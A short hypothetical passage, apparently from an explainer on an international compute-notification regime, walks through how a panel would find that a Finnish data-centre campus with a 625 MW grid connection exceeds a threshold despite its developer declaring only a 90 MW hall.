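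Suppose instead that the developer of this grid-powered campus had applied only for a first hall of 90 MW, and that Finland had sent no notice. A Japanese official reads in the trade press that the grid operator has promised the site 625 MW, and Japan requests a panel. The panel's experts ask for the grid contract. Even at a high overhead ratio of 1.4, a 625 MW connection would support about 446 MW of IT power, and the developer cannot explain why a 90 MW hall needs so much. The panel answers "above" 44 days after Japan's request. Finland then has to send the notice, but the developer can keep building.
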